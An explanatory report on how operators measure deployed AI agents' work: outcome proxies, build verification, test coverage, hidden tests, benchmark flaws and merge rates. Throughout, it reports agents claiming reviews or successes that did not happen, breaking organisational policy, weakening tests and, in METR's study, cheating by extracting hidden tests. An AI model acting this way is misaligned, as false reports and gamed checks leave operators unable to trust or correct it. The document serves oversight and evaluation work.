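# Outcome measurement and operator-visible metrics for deployed AI agents

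## What an operator can see, and what a metric must show

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Most current agents combine a large language model with a program that carries out the model's tool requests and returns the results. Companies use agents to repair software, handle customer requests, process insurance claims and trace faults in computer systems. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does.

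Operators seldom watch an agent work. Instead, they see results and records, such as a passing build, a reviewer's approval, a published item, or a log entry showing who allowed an action. They have to use this evidence to judge whether the agent behaves as intended and how much freedom to give it.

An outcome is what changed in the world because of the agent's work, not how much work it did. Outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe, so operators use a proxy, something countable that stands in for the outcome. In *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, a team first states the outcome it wants, such as fewer errors or lower costs. It then picks proxies that it can measure early and sets thresholds for the gates, the checks a project must pass before it moves from trial to wider use.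 Jönsson and colleagues call these thresholds provisional, because only use in real operations can confirm the value, and they give the most weight to evidence from after deployment. Operators therefore have to make gate decisions using proxies, before the best evidence is available.

### From request to effect

An invented firm runs a web shop and uses an agent to repair its software. A customer complains that clicking "pay" twice produced two charges, and a support worker asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base. The firm's servers then automatically assemble and test the changed software, a step called build verification. If a reviewer accepts the pull request, the change is merged, meaning it becomes part of the code base. Each step leaves a record, and the records come from different sources.

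| Step | Record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A support worker requests the repair | Ticket | The operator's staff |
| The agent reads code and runs commands | Log of tool calls and their results | The program around the model |
| The agent comments on its progress | Running messages | The agent |
| A person or a rule allows a risky command | Permission entry | The operator's tools |
| The agent submits the pull request | List of changed lines | The operator's version-control system |
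| The agent explains the pull request | Description | The agent |
| The firm builds and tests the software | Pass or fail | The operator's build server |
| A reviewer accepts the change | Approval and merge | The reviewer, through the operator's tools |
| A customer clicks "pay" twice | One charge or two | The payment provider |
| The agent reports back | Closing message | The agent |

Only the payment provider's record contains the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, makes the same distinction using a flight booking. The transcript, the complete record of an attempt, may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

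It matters who wrote a record, because the agent's own text is what is being tested. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) studies whether agents can report their progress during a task. At each checkpoint, a program determines the correct answer from the state of the environment before it reads the model's report, so the report never influences that answer. An operator can likewise establish what happened from records the agent did not write, then compare the agent's account with them. Logs of tool calls are better evidence than closing messages, though they too can be incomplete or open to tampering.

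The monitoring software that companies install collects much more than this. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) describes a scheme from IBM Research that records model calls, tool use, database queries and human input, then turns them into measures for different readers. Developers get tool-call frequency and task success rates, while testers get failure rates across repeated runs. Reliability engineers track delay, cost and human input, and business users track revenue, return on investment and customer satisfaction. Many of these measures describe how busy or expensive the agent is. Customer satisfaction and revenue are closer to outcomes, but they also change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

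### Three claims inside "behaves as intended"

An operator who says that an agent behaves as intended is making three claims at once:

1. The agent did the task.
2. The agent stayed within its permissions.
3. The agent's account of its work is true.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The invented firm's agent might stop the double charges but switch off a security check without permission, and then report both actions accurately. Or it might make a sound repair within its permissions but report forty test runs that never took place.

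The evidence for the first claim is the final state of the system that the task was supposed to change. Someone still has to decide in advance which final state counts as success, and that decision can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that a bug in the test environment can also make a score too low by stopping an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve. The institute therefore reads transcripts as well as counting passes.

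A completed task shows little about whether the agent followed the rules. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites results from ST-WebAgentBench, in which web agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking any of the organisation's policies. So more than 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Those agents were far weaker than current ones, and newer results in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, are better. Of its 555 tasks, 165 forbid some action or protect some piece of data. Across sixteen runs with different models, agents respected every prohibition on 84.8% to 95.2% of these restricted tasks, which leaves 8 to 25 tasks per run with a violation. Every model also had a lower completion rate on the restricted tasks than on the others, by 8.8 to 20.0 percentage points, though the paper warns against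 reading this as proof that obeying rules lowers success.

To check permissions, an operator needs the log of what the agent did and a separate statement of what it was allowed to do, which may be stored somewhere the agent never looks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions that a user asked for and that look ordinary, but that break company policy because of a fact stored elsewhere, such as in an identity system or the history of earlier interactions. Each model carried out forbidden actions in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases and made errors in 2 to 8 of 60 harmless ones. The experimenters hid the decisive facts on purpose, so the first figure does not estimate how often such violations happen at work. It does show why an operator cannot tell from the request or the agent's reasoning whether an action was permitted, and has to check the system that holds the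 rule.

Evidence for the third claim comes from comparing the agent's text with records from elsewhere. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and used the tool records to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, and the prompts did not encourage cheating. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In their final reports, agents wrongly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

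Smyth and colleagues' definition does not depend on the quality of the finished work, so the third claim stays separate from the first. They also planted defects in the files and found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. At least in file review, then, a false account of the work is a sign that the work itself may be worse.

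### The parts of a metric

To interpret a metric, a reader needs to know five things. The numerator is the number of cases of interest, and the denominator is the number of cases that could have counted. The unit is what one case consists of, such as a run, a file, a pull request or a customer. The time window is the period in which events count. The source of the verdict is the person, program or outside system that decides whether a case belongs in the numerator. Dashboards usually show the percentage and omit most of these.

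The choice of denominator alone can change how common a problem appears. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 had failed. In 616 of the failed runs, the agent announced a completed action even though the database showed that the task had failed. These "false successes" were about 36% of failed runs and 6% of all runs.

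| Denominator | Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,730 failed runs | 36% | When the agent fails, how often does it announce success? |
| 9,876 runs | 6% | How often does a run end in a false announcement? |
| 8,762 runs that appear successful | 7% | When the agent announces success, how often is that false? |

The last row adds the 616 false successes to the 8,146 real ones, assuming that the agent announced success every time it succeeded. All three shares correctly describe the same 616 runs, so a supplier could advertise the 6% and a critic could quote the 36%. The 7% is the useful number for an operator who has only the closing message, because it is the chance that a job marked finished is actually unfinished.

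In the file reviews, too, the result depends on which runs are counted. Smyth and colleagues report that agents were misleading 80.4% of the time, but this figure covers only the incomplete runs (622 of 774). Across all 1,140 runs, the share is about 55%. That is still very high, but a reader who applies the 80.4% to every review will overestimate the problem by about half.

Changing the unit can also change the reported success rate. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts. If the unit is a set of three independent attempts and all three must succeed, the rate is 0.75³, or about 42%. If one success is enough, it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about the 98% figure, whereas a firm whose customers each get one attempt needs something closer to the 42% figure.

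Time windows matter most where harm is slow to appear. For example, a repair that works on release day may fail at the end of the month, when the accounts close. An operator who counts failures only on the first day will record the repair as a success, and that record will stay wrong unless someone checks again later.

The method used to judge each case can change a figure more than any of these. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, ran two automatic methods over the same 23,247 pull requests to estimate how often agents' descriptions fail to match the code. One scored simple signs, such as whether a description that mentioned tests came with changed test files, and flagged 1.7%. The other compared the texts using a language model's numerical representation of meaning, and flagged 60.0%. When checked against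 600 pull requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, the first method was right in 74% of the cases it flagged and found 55% of the real mismatches. The second found 79% of them, but only 8% of its flags were correct. The 1.7% is clearly the better estimate, although the method behind it misses nearly half of the real mismatches.

Gong and colleagues also report that in 45.4% of mismatches, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. This is a share of the 432 pull requests that annotators judged to be full or partial mismatches. It cannot be applied to agents' pull requests in general, partly because many of the 432 were sampled after the automatic score had flagged them.

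Operators often use a second AI model to judge whether an agent succeeded, but Advani's results suggest caution. He asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation of false from real successes, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing language swayed them whether or not the action had happened. Newer judges may do better than these models from 2024 and 2025. But when a judge treats the agent's prose as evidence, its verdict still depends partly on what the agent claims. The same data suggest a remedy, which is to check the state of the system independently. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could do this, false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail. Telecom tasks differ in other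 ways too, and Advani calls for more such settings to be tested before attributing the whole difference to the independent check.

### How teams check agents' work

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of current practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

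In the survey, 74% of respondents said they evaluate their agents using human checks, 52% using a model as a judge, and 42% using fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 people, and respondents could choose several methods. The answers show only that human checking was the most common method, which is a weaker finding than the paper's summary that deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation."

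Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human review. In two of these cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score. An expert reviewed the responses with low scores, and people also checked a random sample of those with high scores. Without that sample, nobody would notice when the judge was confident but wrong.

Fewer survey respondents (39%) had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or human staff, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 worked without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials comparing two versions on live users. This is partly because an agent's work is hard to judge reliably. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case in which compiling and testing provide a quick check.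 A team automating insurance work learned of errors later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

Teams' reasons for using agents follow a similar pattern. Higher productivity was a reason for 80% of respondents, and lower risk for 12%. Time saved is easy to count, while a reduction in risk takes a long time to demonstrate. Most teams compensated for limited measurement with close human oversight, and 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and the Americas, and the agents of 2025 ran on weaker models than today's. Pan and colleagues prefer that readers treat the findings as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

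"Human checking" can mean very different amounts of work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it ran, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let the agent run freely on prototypes.

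For the review afterwards, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts:

- Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful picture of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries, expecting problems to catch the eye.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and admitted he was "not a judge of Go".

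These are sensible ways to save time, and the developers knew they were accepting less than full certainty. But each one replaces evidence for one of the three claims with something easier to get. Reading the plan assumes that the agent's account is true. The closest measurement, by Smyth and colleagues, covers final reports rather than plans, and it gives little reason to trust what an agent writes. Tests give evidence about whether the agent did the task, but only for what they cover, and almost none about permissions. When the reviewer doesn't know the field, their approval adds hardly any information, yet the operator's records will show it like any other approval.

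### One month at the invented firm

The web shop's agent has now worked for a month. All the figures below are invented, and the calculations that follow use them.

| Invented monthly count | Unit | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Changes the agent proposed | Version-control system |
| 920 | Proposed changes that passed the build | Build server |
| 850 | Proposed changes that reviewers merged | Reviewers, through the version-control system |
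| 10,000 | Separate actions the agent took, such as running a command or editing a file | Program around the model |
| 200 | Items the agent published outside the firm | Publishing tools |

The counts are in three different units. One proposed change can take many actions, and a published item may not involve a code change, so a percentage that combines rows would have no clear meaning.

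## Build verification: what a passing build shows

In the invented month, 920 of the agent's 1,000 proposed changes (92%) passed the build. The meaning of that pass rate depends on what the firm's build server did with each change. The server runs a series of steps and normally stops at the first failure.

### The steps of a build

| Step | What the server does | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
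|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | Downloads the submitted code onto a fresh machine | The code exists only in the agent's workspace | Anything about how the code works |
| Dependencies | Installs the outside libraries that the code uses | A listed library is unavailable, or two versions conflict | A library installs but fails when the program loads it |
| Compilation | Translates the code into a form the machine can run | Grammatical errors and, in many languages, mismatched types of data | The program runs but does the wrong thing |
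| Tests | Runs parts of the program and compares the results with expected ones | The specific failures that the tests look for | Any behaviour that no test checks |
| Packaging | Bundles the program for release | The server cannot assemble the bundle | The bundle lacks a file or setting that the program needs later |
| Trial deployment | Starts the bundle on a machine that resembles the live one | The program crashes at the start or cannot answer a basic request | Failures with real customers, real data or heavy traffic |

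Suppose the agent tries to stop the double charges by disabling the "pay" button after one click. This change could pass all six steps, but a customer who reloads the page and clicks again might still pay twice.

The clean copy matters because an agent's workspace accumulates installed libraries and edited settings that may not be part of the submitted change. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, therefore rebuilds each deployment from the submitted files and checks the rebuilt version.

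A dependency check that only reads a project's code can miss libraries that fail to load. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites results from SetupX, a system that prepares software projects to run. 90% of the projects passed when a program read the code to look for missing libraries, but only 38% passed when the check loaded the libraries.

Compilation failures block few of the changes that agents submit. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined agents' bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. Build failures accounted for 2.1% of them and deployment failures for 3.1%, compared with 18.1% for failed tests and 15.3% for incorrect or incomplete fixes. An operator who sees only a single pass rate can't tell whether an agent's changes fail at the tests or at a more basic step, so it helps to record where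 each change failed.

Packaging adds little evidence about an agent's behaviour, but it identifies the bundle that the evidence applies to. If the firm tests one bundle and releases another, the test results may not apply to the release. Signed build records, which belong with approval traceability, help to show that the tested and released bundles are the same.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) let agents decide whether a deployment worked, then checked their decisions. It gave five models 51 tasks, each of which was to get the code published with a research paper running on a nearly empty cloud machine. Afterwards, a hidden program ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments and inspected the output. The models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had chosen to stop rather than running out of time or steps, and in 60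 of those it had written a report declaring success.

In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent had run a real part of the software before reporting success, but it had tested the wrong thing or too little of the right thing. One agent had to set up AdaLoRA, an efficient method for adapting language models. It wrote a small test around a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. The paper's experiment then failed immediately because it needed a library that the agent had not installed.

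Wang and colleagues also found that a general scan for crashes, missing libraries and compilation errors missed 99 of the 181 failures, which only the check written for that particular experiment caught. The failure rates won't carry over to a web shop, because all the runs used the same agent program, OpenHands, and old research code is harder to install than most business software. But a check written for the specific task will probably still catch failures that a general scan misses. A trial deployment at the invented firm should make a test purchase with two clicks to check for double charges, because the home page can load even if the shop charges customers twice.

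### What the tests reach

Most of what a build shows about behaviour comes from its tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch (a set of code changes) "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests. A correct patch must meet the requirement in every situation the software is meant to handle. How likely a plausible patch is to be correct depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the tests ran in a suitable environment.

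Test coverage of agents' changes is often poor. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of open-source projects on changes that agents had made and the projects had merged. In the Java projects, the existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed. In the Python projects they ran only 27.0%, and for 64.8% of the pull requests they ran none of the changed lines. In those cases, a pass showed at most that the agent hadn't broken something else. These figures come from the 10 Java and 34 Python projects that the researchers managed to build. A firm can measure its own coverage with standard tools.

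A test can run a line of code without checking the result. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, handles special characters in text. One patch made the visible change but left out a necessary change in code that later processes web addresses. It still passed every existing test because the tests checked only the immediate output.

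Agents often write tests for their changes, but these don't always fill the gaps in coverage. Dipongkor and colleagues found that when a pull request changed both code and tests, the new or edited tests increased coverage of the agent's changes in 35.9% of Java cases and 22.5% of Python cases. Some of the Java changes were already fully covered, but most of the Python pull requests without an increase had added tests that ran other code. Agents also use mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components, more heavily. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes that touch tests) added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks are a normal tool and let developers test payment code without charging a real card. But if a mock payment provider always returns "charged once", a test that relies on it can't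 detect a double charge.

A build can also pass because tests never ran. Wu and colleagues recommend that the test runner record each test it finds and its result, so that a skipped test does not look like a passed one. They cite an audit of early program-repair tools, which found that for PHP, the repaired software helped determine whether its own tests passed.

### Four rates worth tracking

The share of changes that pass the build is easy to report, but it combines several things. Four narrower rates are more useful to an operator.

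| Metric | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass build rate | Changes whose first submitted version passed every step | All proposed changes |
| Hidden-test pass rate | Changes that passed tests the agent cannot see or edit | All changes that the operator ran against those tests |
| Test-change rate | Changes that edited, deleted or disabled a test that already existed | All proposed changes |
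| Post-merge breakage rate | Merged changes that broke the build of the main code base within a fixed period, such as seven days | All changes merged at least that long ago |

The first-pass rate shows how often an agent submits work that is ready for the build. Calculating it requires the result of the first attempt, which many datasets lack. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 33,000 pull requests from agents, but it records the build status of only the last version of each, when an agent or a person may have already repaired earlier failures. Its data show that each further failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, but they can't show how often agents passed at the first attempt. An agent that can run the whole build privately before submitting will also have a higher first-pass rate than an equally good agent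 that can't, so operators can fairly compare only agents with the same access.

Hidden tests deal with a different problem. If an agent can see the tests, it can write code that satisfies them and little else. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how large the difference can get. They set agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common file format to the core of an operating system. The visible tests each covered one feature, while the hidden tests combined features that the instructions already required. For a piece of code *c*, the gap is

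Δ(*c*) = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap remained and was larger for weaker models. It also grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, which marks the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The most blatant failure was a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored answers to the visible tests.

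A positive gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the task intended. Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a measure of reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn this behaviour, warns that the hidden tests may just be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, accounts for this by comparing agents with a fixed reference design on the same two sets of cases. In a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 points of reward, and about half of the excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. An operator who only wants to know whether the software works can use the gap as it stands, since the visible tests were too optimistic either way, but someone has to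 read the code before accusing the agent of gaming the tests.

Hidden tests also lose value if the agent receives the results and tries again, because it can gradually adapt to tests it has never seen. Wu and colleagues therefore advise withholding both the tests and the results until the choice of patch is final. A firm could ask its staff to write a few tests for each important function, store them where the agent has no access, and run them once on the submitted version.

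Changes to existing tests deserve attention because an agent can make a build pass by weakening the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways to do this, including editing a test's expected result, removing a comparison, marking a test to be skipped and altering the sample data. A metric that counts only deleted test files would miss most of these. But many such edits are legitimate. For example, if a shop changes its delivery charge, a test that expects the old charge has to change too.

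The rate therefore needs a baseline, and *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) provides one. The study compared 18,375 merged Java pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of an agent. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving agents had 24% to 30% lower odds of editing existing tests, 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests, and at least 50% higher odds of adding tests. So agents in this sample did not tamper with tests more than people did, at least in work that reviewers accepted. A firm whose agent edits existing tests more often than its human programmers do has reason to review those edits individually.

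The post-merge breakage rate includes failures that no build of a single change could have found. For example, one change may rename a function while another adds a new use of the old name. Each passes alone, but the build fails once both are merged. Breakage can also come from people merging a change despite failed checks, which *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines as a separate practice. The operator should count those merges separately rather than blame the agent for all of them. A low breakage rate shows that changes are compatible, but it adds little evidence that they do the right thing, because the same tests run before and after merging.

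### METR's comparison of tests with maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which experienced programmers reviewed patches that had already passed tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had screened for fairness. The benchmark's automated grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen and counts a patch as a success if it passes them all.

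METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used Python projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI. For each patch, they said whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

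Reviewers differ and standards change over time, so METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%.

After the adjustment, the automated grader's pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. Chance alone could put the true baseline about 13 points above or below 68%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

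Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. In both cases the tests had missed a real fault. Other rejected patches worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which METR classed as poor code quality. Because these patches worked, the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests approved faulty code. GPT-5 was notably weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

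The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so an operator can't just subtract 24 points from its own pass rate. METR expressed the same results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts.

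METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after criticism. The maintainers had no live build tools, because METR could not keep these working on old versions of the projects. They knew only that the patches had passed tests, and they may also have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers one benchmark, and its newest model dates from late 2025, so current agents may do better. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, whereas the next section covers merge rates in real repositories.

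### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a patch that works. METR asked its maintainers to review 31 patches that the grader had failed, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems involved. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and a larger audit found wrongful rejections to be more common.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were hard for models, so this share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the unaudited problems.

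In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for Pylint, a program that checks Python code, loaded a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't mentioned. A problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

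Scores on the same benchmark were also too high because models had seen problems from it in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed that 200 of these were broken, while human engineers counted 249. Many had tests that were too strict, but some had tests so lenient that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers named lenient tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review did so in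 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since broken tests make its models' failures look less serious. But the examples come from public code that anyone can inspect, and the report on SWE-bench Pro also describes flaws that made scores too high. Programmers at a company often write tests the same way, each to fit one particular solution. An operator should therefore examine a sample of failed builds as well as passed ones, or it may blame the agent for faults in the tests.

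### How cheating changes a score

A hidden test works only if the agent can't access it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it used its own software tasks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

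METR then had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the decision changed the result enormously.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

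The same runs of one model gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20. METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

An agent can pass a build by switching off a test or copying a known answer. The operator should decide how to score such cases before it sees the results, and report their number separately. For the operator's purposes, counting them as failures makes most sense, because the pass gives no evidence that the agent did the task and breaking the rules is itself a failure. The success count will still include any cheating that nobody detects.

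### How many passing changes are correct

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 changes made by the invented firm's agent are correct and 300 are faulty, and that the build passes 98% of the correct changes and 78% of the faulty ones. These figures, which are also invented, give the firm's overall pass rate of 92%.

| Invented figures | Correct | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
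| Passed the build | 686 | 234 | 920 |
| Failed the build | 14 | 66 | 80 |

Of the 920 changes that passed the build, 686 are correct, or about 75%. Before the build, any given change had a 70% chance of being correct, so a pass raises that chance by only about five percentage points. A failure is more informative here, because 66 of the 80 changes that failed are faulty.

The build stops 66 of the 300 faulty changes, which is a catch rate of 22% and a miss rate of 78%. It also wrongly stops 2% of correct changes, which is its false alarm rate. If the firm improved its tests to catch 60% of faulty changes without more false alarms, only 120 faulty changes would get through, and 85% of the passing changes would be correct. But the pass rate on the dashboard would fall from 92% to about 81%, and a manager who watched only that number would think the agent had got worse.

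The firm can't tell from the pass rate alone which situation it is in. A better agent might make 900 correct changes and 100 faulty ones, and the build might pass 98% of the correct changes and 38% of the faulty ones. It would then pass 882 correct changes and 38 faulty ones, again 920 in total, and 96% of the passing changes would be correct.

To tell these cases apart, the firm needs to know its catch rate. It can estimate this with seeded tests, which means submitting changes that it knows to be faulty and counting how many the build stops. If *x* is the share of the agent's changes that are correct, then

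0.98*x* + 0.78(1 − *x*) = 0.92,

which gives *x* = 0.70. The answer is very sensitive to the miss rate, however. If the true miss rate were 72%, the same calculation would give 77% correct changes, and if it were 84%, it would give 57%. Seeded faults may also be easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes. The firm would get a more direct answer by choosing some of the 920 passing changes at random and having someone check thoroughly whether each one does what the ticket asked.

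## Reviewers' acceptance: merge rates and what happens after merging

Reviewers at the invented firm merged 850 of the 920 changes that passed the build (92%), or 85% of all the changes the agent proposed. Reviewers can notice problems that tests miss, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected about half of the patches that had passed. But a merge shows only that someone accepted a change, whether or not they read it carefully.

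Five metrics describe acceptance and what follows it. To revert a change is to undo it after merging.

| Metric | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | Changes that reviewers merged | All proposed changes, or only those with a decision |
| Approval without changes | Merged changes that nobody altered after the first submission | All merged changes |
| Time to decision | Median time from submission to merging or closing | Changes with a decision |
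| Revert rate | Merged changes that someone undid within a fixed period | Changes merged at least that long ago |
| Later-fix rate | Merged changes that a later change corrected within a fixed period | Changes merged at least that long ago |

### Merge rates in the AIDev collection

AIDev is a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to projects on GitHub. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) studied a version they downloaded in November 2025, which contains 33,596 pull requests from five agents to projects with at least 100 stars. The projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging, while 6.9% were still open. The merge rate is about 77% if the open ones are excluded.

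Ehsani and colleagues break down the same 33,596 pull requests by agent. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) do the same in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* for a larger version of the dataset, which has 71,677 pull requests and runs to October 2025.

| Agent | Merge rate, 33,596 pull requests | Merge rate, 71,677 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 52.4% |
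| Claude Code | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 50.8% |
| Google Jules | Not included | 58.1% |
| All agents | 71.5% | 67.6% |

The overall merge rate fell between the two versions, although four of the five agents that appear in both had higher rates in the second. The main reason is that Codex, which has the highest rate, supplied 65% of the pull requests in the first version and only 50% in the second. If the five agents had kept their original shares, the overall rate would have risen to about 72.5%. A firm that runs several agents could see its overall merge rate fall just because it gave more of its work to an agent with a lower rate.

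Yu and colleagues found a case where the mix of agents reversed a result. Pull requests with a line crediting a co-author had a merge rate 21.8 percentage points lower than the rest. When they excluded Codex, which rarely adds that line, the merge rate for pull requests with the line was 23.7 points higher than the rest.

### Why the rates do not rank the agents

In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. An agent that mostly writes documentation will therefore tend to have a higher merge rate than an equally good agent that mostly fixes bugs.

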